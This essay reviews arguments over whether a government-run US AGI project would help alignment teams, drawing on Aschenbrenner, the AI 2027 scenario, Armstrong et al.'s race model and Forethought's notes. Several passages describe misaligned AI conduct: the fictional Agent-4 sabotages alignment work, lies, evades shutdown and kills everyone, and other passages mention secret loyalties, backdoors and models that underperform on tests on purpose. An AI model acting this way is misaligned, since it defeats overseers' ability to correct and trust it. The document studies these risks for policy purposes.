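In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of online essays. In the essay "IV. The Project", he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that the last stage of the work would happen in a secure government facility.

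He expected AI systems to be able to do AI researchers' work by about 2027. A lab could then run a huge number of copies, which might fit a decade of progress into a year. Its alignment team would spend that year checking one new model after another, without knowing whether methods that worked on the last would work on the next. A few extra months at that point could be worth more than years of earlier research, because the team would have the dangerous models to study and capable AI systems to help.

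The project could only use those months if it had a lead, and a lab can lose its lead overnight if someone steals its model's weights. Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not protect their weights and methods from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that a government could. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders can't check that claim, but no lab has shown that it could keep out a state. The paper also cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

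In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States and its allies would have a "margin of error" in the dangerous period ahead only if they kept a healthy lead. A project with such a lead could pause, run more tests, discard a model that failed them and still finish first.

For an alignment team this offer is attractive, because managers could no longer cite domestic competition as a reason to refuse it time or chips. But a lead would allow the project to slow down without requiring it to. A government that merged the labs out of fear of China would be reluctant to give up months of its lead for tests that might find nothing. The commission wanted its programme to reach AGI first, which is a different goal from making AGI safe. The Manhattan Project did not slow down after its officials learned that Germany had no bomb.

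The government has also not followed Aschenbrenner's timetable closely. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts as of 21 May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of the political proposals were not. The labs had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create a project. Dubach calls this verdict provisional, since some of the deadlines run to 2027 or later. If the technology keeps to the schedule and the government doesn't, officials may have to set up a project in a few weeks during an emergency, with little time to get researchers security clearances, move equipment or decide who runs the alignment work.

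### Altman's remark and the case for more time

Sam Altman has suggested, in much less detail, that it might be better if building AGI were a government project. He made the comment while answering questions on X, on the weekend before 2 March according to Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Altman had wondered more than once what would happen if the government nationalized the labs, and said, "I obviously don't know."

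Sam Altman had a reason to sound friendly to the government just after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, though he would have lost control of his company in a takeover. He also did not seem to trust the government completely. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes him calling the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". His remark about a takeover shows that the head of a leading lab doesn't assume private development is best, but it adds little to the argument about safety.

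OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave better support to the idea that alignment researchers need more time. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He has seen OpenAI's newest models and has a commercial interest in continuing, so his doubt carries some weight. But it doesn't show which way of slowing down is best. A law or agreement covering every lab could also buy time, and would leave each alignment team in place.

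### The merged project in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of how consolidation might help is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about an American lab called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo is the former OpenAI researcher who counted the departures from the company's safety staff in 2024. The scenario is meant as a forecast and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, and the government has a large say in the project in both.

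In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027, and by September DeepCent is only two months behind. After the theft, the Pentagon requires a security clearance for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and most employees get one quickly. The company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, some people with suspect political views, and some who sympathize with AI safety, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers.

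The proposal describes this loss of staff as only somewhat damaging, since AI systems already do most of the research. That may be true of progress in general, but the loss matters more for alignment, because the more of the research AI systems do, the more the project depends on the few people who can check whether those systems are honest.

In September 2027 the remaining alignment researchers find evidence that Agent-4, the newest model, is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its results on some alignment tasks improve, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Their measurements of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover far more often than its work requires. They ask managers to stop using it and go back to the older Agent-3. The managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could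 give China the lead.

A whistleblower then leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. In October the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain and sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. The alignment researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that the whole project depends on it. Less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is close behind. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while the company carries on at almost full speed.

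In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers after a quick check, multiplying its total expertise by five. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 separately, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English that people can read. It is also much slower at research. Safer-1 makes algorithmic progress 20 times as fast as the ordinary human pace, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

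OpenBrain loses its lead because of that delay and recovers it through consolidation. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders agree in return for places in the new project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. Hundreds of alignment researchers join over the following weeks, and in January 2028 they produce Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. By February its successor speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 for DeepCent's best model.

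In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite the alignment team's warnings. According to the scenario's summary, the AI's remaining opponents lose credibility, and it gains enough influence over the American government that officials are very unlikely to shut it down. Once it has enough robots, it releases a bioweapon that kills everyone.

The slowdown ending gives the best available picture of how a takeover could help an alignment team. The team gains colleagues, computing power and the authority to retire the company's best model. The authority, however, comes from a committee vote held before the merger, in response to a leak and public anger, and the vote would have tied if one member of the majority had changed sides. The merger then makes up for the resulting delay.

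The story also depends on the government vetting people unusually fast. Several dozen outside experts start work within weeks, a fraction of the usual wait for a top-secret clearance. OpenBrain's own team must also have been tiny. If adding 40 newcomers made it five times larger, and each counted as much as an existing member, it had ten people before they arrived. Some of the safety sympathizers the company pushed out in May would have been useful in October.

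Even in the hopeful ending, the merged project does not keep prioritizing safety. When OpenBrain regains its lead, the president chooses to race for superiority over China rather than seek a deal. In April 2028, some people at the project beg for more time to check Safer-4, a superhuman model whose safety case was written mostly by other AI systems. They don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind again.

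Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that they did not recommend either ending, and that the slowdown ending rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment. Their advice has since moved away from a single project. In July 2026 their non-profit, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

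AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the original story's starting point. It puts two strong competitors just one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A merger would help more in this scenario. In the original, OpenBrain's nearest rival was Chinese, so absorbing the American labs did not directly lengthen its lead. A lab with two domestic rivals a month behind has almost no safety margin until someone merges them or makes them all slow down.

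### A mathematical model of the race

A much simpler argument for merging labs comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models how much safety competing teams would choose if each wanted to build the first powerful AI.

In their model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of safety.

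A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much teams mind losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ sets how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, a team gains little by dropping its precautions, because differences in ability usually decide the race.

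Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the easiest case to solve, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, because it now also wins the races it would have lost by less than ε. The team can expect s if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival wins, so winning is worth an extra se. The expected gain from lowering safety is therefore ε × se/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

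At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams choose total safety whenever μ is at least ne. When μ is lower, the paper gives the probability of disaster as 1 − μ/(ne), so more teams (n) or more enmity between them (e) make the winner less safe.

In the simplest case, μ = 1 and e = 1, and the safety level is 1/n. Five teams each choose 0.2. A team that cut its safety by ε would gain and lose the same amount, 0.2ε, so it has no reason to change, and the race ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. If four of the teams are American labs and the government merges them, two teams are left, each chooses 0.5, and the risk of disaster falls to 50 percent. The merger makes the winner two and a half times as safe. That comparison is more useful than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts because they depend on values of μ and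 e picked for convenience.

### How much staff loss would cancel the gain

Armstrong and colleagues assume that nothing is lost in a merger. The cases of 2024 to 2026 suggest that a merged project could lose a large part of its alignment team. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, estimates the effect. It assumes that the safety a project achieves falls in proportion to the alignment capacity it loses, and that the equilibrium stays fixed, so both remaining teams still aim for 0.5. A merged project that kept 80 percent of its capacity would then achieve 0.4. One that kept 40 percent would achieve 0.2, the same as each of the five separate labs, so losing 60 percent would erase the merger's gain in safety.

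The invented team of 20 that needed clearances before any access had nine members left after a year, a loss of 55 percent. A merged project with that loss would achieve 0.225, slightly more than the 0.2 achieved by five competing labs. If one of the nine then resigned, the loss would reach 60 percent and the project would do no better than the separate labs. In the first eight months, with only two members cleared, it would achieve 0.05, a quarter of the labs' figure. If the takeover happened during the final stage of a race, the rest of the race would probably fall within those eight months.

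The foreign team also matters, because it wins half the time in the model. It raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.5, since it now faces one competitor instead of four. If the merged project had lost 60 percent of its alignment capacity, the average chance that the winner's AI succeeded would be 0.35, still better than 0.2. But this benefit depends on a Chinese lab becoming more careful because the American labs had merged. That lab would still have Chinese competitors, and the research group Forethought warns that Beijing might treat the merger as a threat and speed up.

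Greater hostility would shrink the gain. If the five teams began with an enmity of 0.5, because American labs mind losing to one another less than they would mind losing to China, they would each choose 0.4. If the merger turned the race into a contest between two states and raised enmity to 1, the two teams would choose 0.5. The merged project would then lose its advantage if it gave up only 20 percent of its alignment capacity.

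### Why knowing the rivals makes the race more dangerous

The paper's most surprising result is that information makes disaster more likely. Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second best. The second team can still win by being reckless, but only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can expect a payoff of just under s − Δ from winning that way, and s(1 − e) from letting the leader win. It stops trying to win when these payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

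The model comes closest to Aschenbrenner's argument here. When enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a team with a lead of 0.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. A team that knows its rival is right behind it has to give up nearly all its precautions. When nobody knows who is ahead, teams choose a moderate safety level and keep to it.

With μ = e = 1, the average gap between the top two teams is 1/(n + 1), or one-sixth for five teams and one-third for two. A merger still makes the winner safer, but by less, and a smaller loss of staff cancels the gain. The last column of the table is again not from the paper, and assumes as before that safety falls in proportion to lost alignment capacity.

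| What the teams know | Winner's average safety, five teams | Winner's average safety, two teams | Loss of alignment capacity that cancels the merged project's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.17 | 0.33 | 50% |

In the example, the clearance rule reduced the team by 55 percent after a year, so if capabilities are known, the merged project would be less safe than the separate labs.

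Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams knew almost nothing about who was ahead, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now know far more, because they test their models on the same public benchmarks and can use one another's products. A classified project would hide some of this information again. In the model, hiding it reduces the danger, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach agreements. Secrecy would also cut the alignment team off from outside researchers, which the model does not account for.

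When each team knows only its own capability, a merger can increase the risk of disaster. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a 4.7 percent risk of disaster for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. This small difference appears only when ability matters much more than cutting corners. When ability matters less, "Racing to the Precipice" recommends encouraging groups to merge.

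### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team can achieve safety whenever it accepts the delay. But an alignment team may have plenty of time and still not know how to make an AI system safe. Extra months help if the team has promising methods and people who can test them. Their model includes neither, so the assumption that safety falls in proportion to the staff lost is only a guess. The true loss could be larger if the most specialized members left, or smaller if AI systems could do much of the work, as in *AI 2027*.

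The model is also biased against a merger because it draws the merged team's capability from the same range as every other team's, as if combining four labs added nothing to their chips or talent. If the American project pooled its computing power as OpenBrain does, its expected lead would be longer and it could take more precautions. Every team in the model also has the same enmity and chooses its safety level only once, although the paper suggests that later versions could drop both assumptions. In a real race, a government could give up more of its lead for safety after a frightening test, or none of it after a Chinese breakthrough.

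In *AI Arms Race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested adding a government regulator. The reader also pointed out that a team might need some kinds of safety to make its AI work at all, in which case precautions would not always slow it down. If a regulator required all five teams to keep their safety at 0.5 or above, the winner would be as safe as it is after the merger, and no alignment researcher would have to change employer or apply for a clearance. But an American regulator could not impose the rule on a foreign team, which would win more often if it kept choosing 0.2.

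The paper also doesn't distinguish between voluntary and forced mergers. It mentions joint projects as a way to build trust and lower enmity, which suggests that it assumes willing partners. A government could reduce the number of labs just as quickly by force, but researchers who resented the merger would be more likely to leave, and the project would have fewer people to use the time it had gained.

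## Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several

The main argument for merging the American labs is that a project with no domestic rivals could use its lead to work on safety. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed that benefit against the drawbacks of a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published in December 2024 and updated the following March. They call it a rough research note. They are most confident that nobody should feel sure centralizing would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power, a drawback that the mathematical race model leaves out.

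Forethought defines centralizing as merging all the projects that are trying to build AGI, or shutting down all but the leader, so that a single organization does all the pretraining. It treats "Western" as American, and counts Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centres are in the United States. Strict rules for several separate labs do not count as centralizing. Forethought is therefore partly comparing a merger with separate labs that a government regulates well, which makes the merger look less necessary. In 2026 the US president opposed regulating the industry, so the realistic alternative to a merger was worse than the one Forethought had in mind. Forethought also writes about national strategy and says little about staff, so most of the consequences for alignment teams have to be inferred.

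### Competition between Western labs

A merger would reduce racing between Western labs, but Hadshar and Davidson think the gain could be modest, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation can slow separate labs. Competition can also raise standards by giving labs reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

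A company that recruits staff by claiming to be careful has a reason to fund an alignment team whose work is good publicity. A national project would have much less need to impress people, so its alignment team would lose one of its arguments for a budget.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argued that this upward competition had not happened. The commenter said labs had shared little safety research that bore directly on their products, and few customers seemed to care when OpenAI's safety team disappeared. A lab that solved alignment would also have to give its competitors valuable intellectual property before they could use the solution, whereas in a merged project they would be colleagues. The commenter became more sceptical in 2025, after several companies released models that blatantly lied and people kept using them. One of the two authors,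 apparently Davidson, agreed, but doubted that a government-led project would do much better by default. By then he thought two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

### The effect on the race with China

A country with a longer lead has less need to race. Speeding up American development could therefore leave more time for safety later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable. Merging the labs would pool their chips and might lengthen the lead. But China might centralize in response, perhaps faster than the United States, since Beijing already directs its labs in many ways. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the US government had created the project to beat China, pausing would be politically harder.

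A LessWrong reader objected that China's incentive to steal a model should depend on what the model can do, not on who owns it. The authors answered that merging the projects would signal to Beijing that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States meant to dominate. The reader found this plausible, but added that a government might also centralize to make AI safe, which could provoke a different reaction. The authors thought a safety motive much less likely, given how often American politicians talk about beating China.

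In the earlier example, a domestic rival is one month behind and a Chinese lab is eight months behind. If a merger's pooled chips added three months to the lead over China and China's reaction removed five, that lead would shrink, as Hadshar and Davidson fear, to six months. But the merged project's nearest rival would then be six months behind instead of one, so its alignment team could still have more time than before. The team would have less time only if China closed almost the whole gap or if officials refused to use the lead for alignment work. The officials' refusal seems more likely, because they would have justified the merger by the need to win. A rule that slowed both American labs would probably alarm Beijing less than a merger.

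### Protecting the weights

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. It would also attract more determined thieves, perhaps earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think that the government could also protect several labs, and that one very large project might be harder to secure. In their example, the government merges three labs of 100 employees each and expands the project to 1,000 people to beat China, so 700 more people can leak its secrets.

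A reader worked through the opposite case with invented figures. If spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing from one central project, their chance against each of three labs might fall to 33 percent because they have to divide their effort. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent, so several labs can be less secure overall even when each is harder to steal from. One of the authors replied that each lab only has to be secure enough, and expected the government to be able to protect two to five labs against most state hackers.

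Theft matters to an alignment team because it can wipe out the lead that the team was counting on. Strong security also burdens the team with clearances, isolated computers and fewer conversations with outsiders. But several separate labs with government-grade security would face most of the same burdens, which weakens them as an argument against merging. Some security measures also help the team directly, since an isolated network makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out.

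### Pooled chips and slow offices

Pooling chips should speed up development, while bureaucracy and a loss of innovation should slow it down. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post thought the slowdown would be the larger effect, because an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging, and one project would probably make them worse than the best of several competitors would. Hadshar tentatively agreed, but said that a very large increase in computing power could change her mind.

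John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, called the slowdown the most important consideration and counted it in favour of merging. If nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, anything that delays it gives researchers more time. In the LessWrong comments he compared AI with nuclear fusion, which many groups studied in the 1960s. He said progress then slowed drastically because one faction won most of the government money for ever larger tokamaks (doughnut-shaped reactors that hold hot gas in a magnetic field). Another reader replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and materials, so the difficulty may have caused the centralization rather than the reverse. A co-author of the paper accepted that Wentworth's position was reasonable but did not want indiscriminate slowness, because reducing the risks of AI takes competence.

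Bureaucracy helps an alignment team only if it delays the people building more capable models for longer than it delays the team. The same purchasing rules and approvals would apply to both. When the Army reorganized safety work at Los Alamos in 1946, the laboratory went most of a year without its own safety engineer. Wentworth suspects that better fusion reactor designs exist and that nobody found them because one approach got the funding. A single project could likewise put its money into one alignment method before anyone knows which methods will work.

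### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson's main concern is that a single project would give a few people too much power. It would have more resources than any of the labs it replaced, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country.

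One route to that outcome involves alignment staff. Hadshar and Davidson worry about "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies in an AI system to favour its developers or some small group. A model might give advice that subtly served that group, or contain a backdoor. An alignment team is well placed to find such a loyalty, and would also know how to install one. While several labs compete, outside experts have a better chance of catching a loyalty that one lab's managers have hidden or ordered. Inside a single classified project, a researcher who found one might have to report it to the people who ordered it.

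Concentrating AI development in one project also changes the consequences of successful alignment. A model that reliably does what its operators want gives them more power, whether or not they answer to voters. Some researchers would probably refuse to do alignment work for a single unaccountable project even if they trusted its technical safety, and they are among the people most likely to raise other objections.

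The government could build checks into a single project by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, publishing its risk analyses, and forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because they would rest on policy, whereas a company that hoards its best product can lose customers to a rival. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring the rules once it had enormous power. An alignment team's right to stop a release would be another such rule and could fail in the same way.

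Having several labs may not spread power very far either. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher expect great economic inequality even with many developers, and point out that someone seeking power could still use extortion. They consider the net effect unclear. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to cause human extinction. Hadshar and Davidson concede in a footnote that fierce competition could make it easier for a chief executive to skip the checks that would reveal secret loyalties.

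### Why they would rather improve either outcome

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing is probably bad because its main drawback is large and its benefits are doubtful. They expect China to speed up, and they think regulation could handle most of the racing at home. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many alignment researchers would estimate. A LessWrong reader argued that the danger of a few people holding too much power matters only if people, rather than the AI, end up in control. On that view, a researcher who thought an AI takeover likely should care most about whether the first project to succeed is careful. Hadshar and Davidson replied that a merger could still raise the risk of AI takeover by intensifying the race with China, so a higher estimate of that risk does not settle the question.

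Forethought recommends improving both the single-project and multiple-project outcomes while leaving the choice between them open. It thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of a single project is much greater than the difference between one project and several. A reader added a practical reason for this approach. The president and a few advisers would decide whether to merge the labs, but would leave the details to more junior officials, who are easier to reach and have more time to listen. Forethought also rejects the argument that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs might reduce the number of labs, but two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it.

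Forethought suggests one limited design in which a central project would do only pretraining and safety testing, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would fine-tune and sell them. This would divide alignment work between employers. Researchers in the central project would see each new model first, while those in the companies would study how later training changed it. Much of a model's behaviour comes from that later training, so neither group could do the whole job alone.

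### One failure or one success

The most direct reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that more projects mean more chances to build something disastrous. One reader compared each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn that contains some misaligned systems. The reader argued that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one does good, because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them. If each project independently has a 5 percent chance of catastrophic failure, the chance of at least one failure is 5 percent with one project and 23 percent with five.

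Davidson answered that one responsible lab could also save the others. It might find an alignment method that works on much more capable systems, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training creates power-seeking models, or show that a careful company can make money. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

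The dispute depends on whether one project's success can make up for the others' failures. If each project has a 40 percent chance of solving alignment, again independently, a single project fails 60 percent of the time. Five projects end in disaster 99 percent of the time if any failure is fatal, but only 8 percent of the time if one success is enough. Real projects would not be independent, since they read the same research and might share blind spots, which would bring both figures closer to 60 percent. Davidson thought that one good lab could outweigh several bad ones for the next few years, but that a single bad one might do more harm than several good ones could offset once one system could design world-ending weapons.

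A merger would let the alignment teams share everything they knew, but they would probably have to apply it to one model under one set of managers.

### Halting one project or many

Barnett and Scher think a single project could make it easier to slow or halt AI development later, because fewer developers would have to agree. The project could even switch to working on the technology needed to enforce a halt. A LessWrong reader argued that if researchers in a single project found early evidence of scheming, meaning that a model was secretly working against its developers, they could investigate before anyone went further. If there were several competing projects, the others might continue regardless.

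A single project would give an alignment team's objections more force, since one decision could stop every large training run in the country. But if the decision went against the team, there would be no other lab whose managers might take its warning more seriously.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, and they do not recommend a national project. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both a national project and lightly regulated private labs, and the risk of war as higher under a national project. But they think the United States may start one anyway, and they list safety teams among the institutions the project should take over from the labs. They suggest strengthening those institutions beforehand so that the project inherits better ones.

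### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke, who had argued alongside Deric Cheng that the government would gradually take control of the labs, wrote a more fundamental objection with Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing and try to show that they make racing self-defeating. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and understand this.

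If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project close to success as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear retaliation. Three things could prevent an attack. China and Russia might not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide the project, but the data centres would be hard to conceal. Or China and Russia might think they could win the race, but that would require a contest so close that the safety buffer would be "completely absent".

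Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead so that a project would have room to slow down. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead long enough to be useful for safety is also long enough to provoke an attack. They add that a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, because other countries would otherwise catch up. Control methods might not work on systems far more capable than those they were designed for, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. The race would also push governments to move money and chips from control research to building stronger models.

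The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions, but the claim that the buffer disappears completely is too strong. The buffer could shrink without disappearing, since a rival several months behind might still hold back if it had some hope of catching up or feared retaliation more than defeat. If AI improves gradually, being first is not decisive, so an attack makes less sense and there is less reason for a national project.

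Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. They infer that even very imperfect inspections could support an agreement. The numbers are only illustrative, and a government that expected to control superintelligence easily would put a much higher value on racing alone.

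Later work has taken up the argument. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A moratorium would give alignment researchers time without a merger, although they could work only on existing models and any new ones it allowed.

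### What depends on who is in charge

The people running a single project would determine whether it used its lead for safety, whether it respected the limits on its power, and how well it used its chips. A single project would be easy to halt, but that is an advantage only if someone is willing to halt it. One LessWrong commenter stopped reading an article weighing the benefits of a national project because he expected Trump to appoint someone who would not care about the dangers.

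Other effects of a merger would occur under almost any leader. Beijing would see the merger but could not be sure of its purpose. Spies would have a single, more valuable target, outside experts would be less able to check the models, and researchers would have no rival labs to move to. The urn argument, which favours a merger, does not depend on the leader's character either, though a careful leader would improve the odds on each draw.

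Leaders can also change much faster than institutions. Dixy Lee Ray took reactor safety research away from Milton Shaw within months of becoming chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and a later appointee could have reversed such a decision just as quickly. Researchers who supported a merger because they trusted the person in charge would give up their other options for a leader who might serve only a few years.

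### A project run by several countries

To reduce this dependence on one government, Forethought's later note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (26 January 2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organization that several countries set up to run communications satellites. Its author calls the note work in progress and does not plan to pursue it further. The author shares Hadshar and Davidson's worry about concentrated power but, unlike them, tentatively prefers an international project to regulated private labs.

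The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract the work out to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so alignment researchers at a chosen company could keep their employer, colleagues and tools. Those at other companies would have to move or study older models. The members would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and the resulting lead would let the project pause for months at dangerous points. The author also expects shared control to attract talented people who would not want to work for a purely American project, and to make them more willing to accept tiresome security rules.

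The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. These decisions include the choice of lab, the basic principles of the model's behaviour, and when to deploy a model. An alignment team that failed to persuade American officials could still hope to persuade the other members. Budgets are not among the listed decisions, so a simple majority could presumably cut the team's computing power.

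The plan's share structure could still give the United States the veto-proof majority that the plan tries to avoid. Companies may buy some of the 23 percent of shares set aside for later investors, but shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percent of shares that carry votes, just over two-thirds. The only check on that majority would then be the requirement that six founding members agree, which the draft treaty in the note's appendix omits.

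The plan would also limit researchers' options if they left. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project without its permission, so an American researcher who resigned in protest could not continue that work in London, Toronto or Tokyo.

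## Safeguards for safety work inside a state-run project

Forethought wants people to work on improving a national project before one exists, although Hadshar and Davidson doubted that rules inside such a project would last. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote the fullest published set of such rules in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She assumes that the US government has put all American AGI development under its direct control, and asks how it could make the project less dangerous. She based her answer on interviews with an unstated number of experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable, and leaves aside the danger of concentrated power, Hadshar and Davidson's main concern. Nobody has tried her design, so the evidence for it comes from other dangerous industries.

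The design has seven features:

- rules for getting warnings to the project's leaders
- procedures for pausing work
- a board with binding authority
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates risk
- a division that tracks other countries' progress and plans for crises
- a research project on how to verify international agreements
- a plan for using AI systems as researchers

The last three safeguards affect alignment staff less directly. The division that tracks rivals would be separate from the people building AGI, who might otherwise exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. The verification research could take place in a national laboratory, under looser clearance rules than the main project. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't suggest it, but that laboratory could also employ some of the foreign researchers whom a classified project would exclude. She does want a hard limit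 on how much AI systems may speed up the research, warning that if they made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking the work.

### Separate teams and compulsory reports

Hastings-Woodhouse would give each safety research agenda its own sub-team, because nobody knows which agenda will work. The teams would meet regularly to compare results and could merge if one approach looked especially promising. This partly answers the worry that a single project would commit to one alignment method too early.

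But the teams would share control of their research agendas with the board, the project's leaders and the division that tracks rivals. The design also reserves no computing power for safety, so managers could keep every team and give nearly all the chips to one of them. OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of computing power even though the company had publicly promised it 20 percent. Hastings-Woodhouse says little about who could join the project, although clearance rules could remove half an alignment team before it started work.

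Technical teams would have to report on their models at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. They would also report each time "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew by a set amount. In 2025, OpenAI's framework required new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A model that deliberately did badly on tests might never trigger a capability report, but the other reports do not depend on test results.

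Each report would go to the board, named officials, the auditors and the risk team, so a single manager would find it hard to bury. General Groves was able to hold back the Szilard petition because it had to pass through him.

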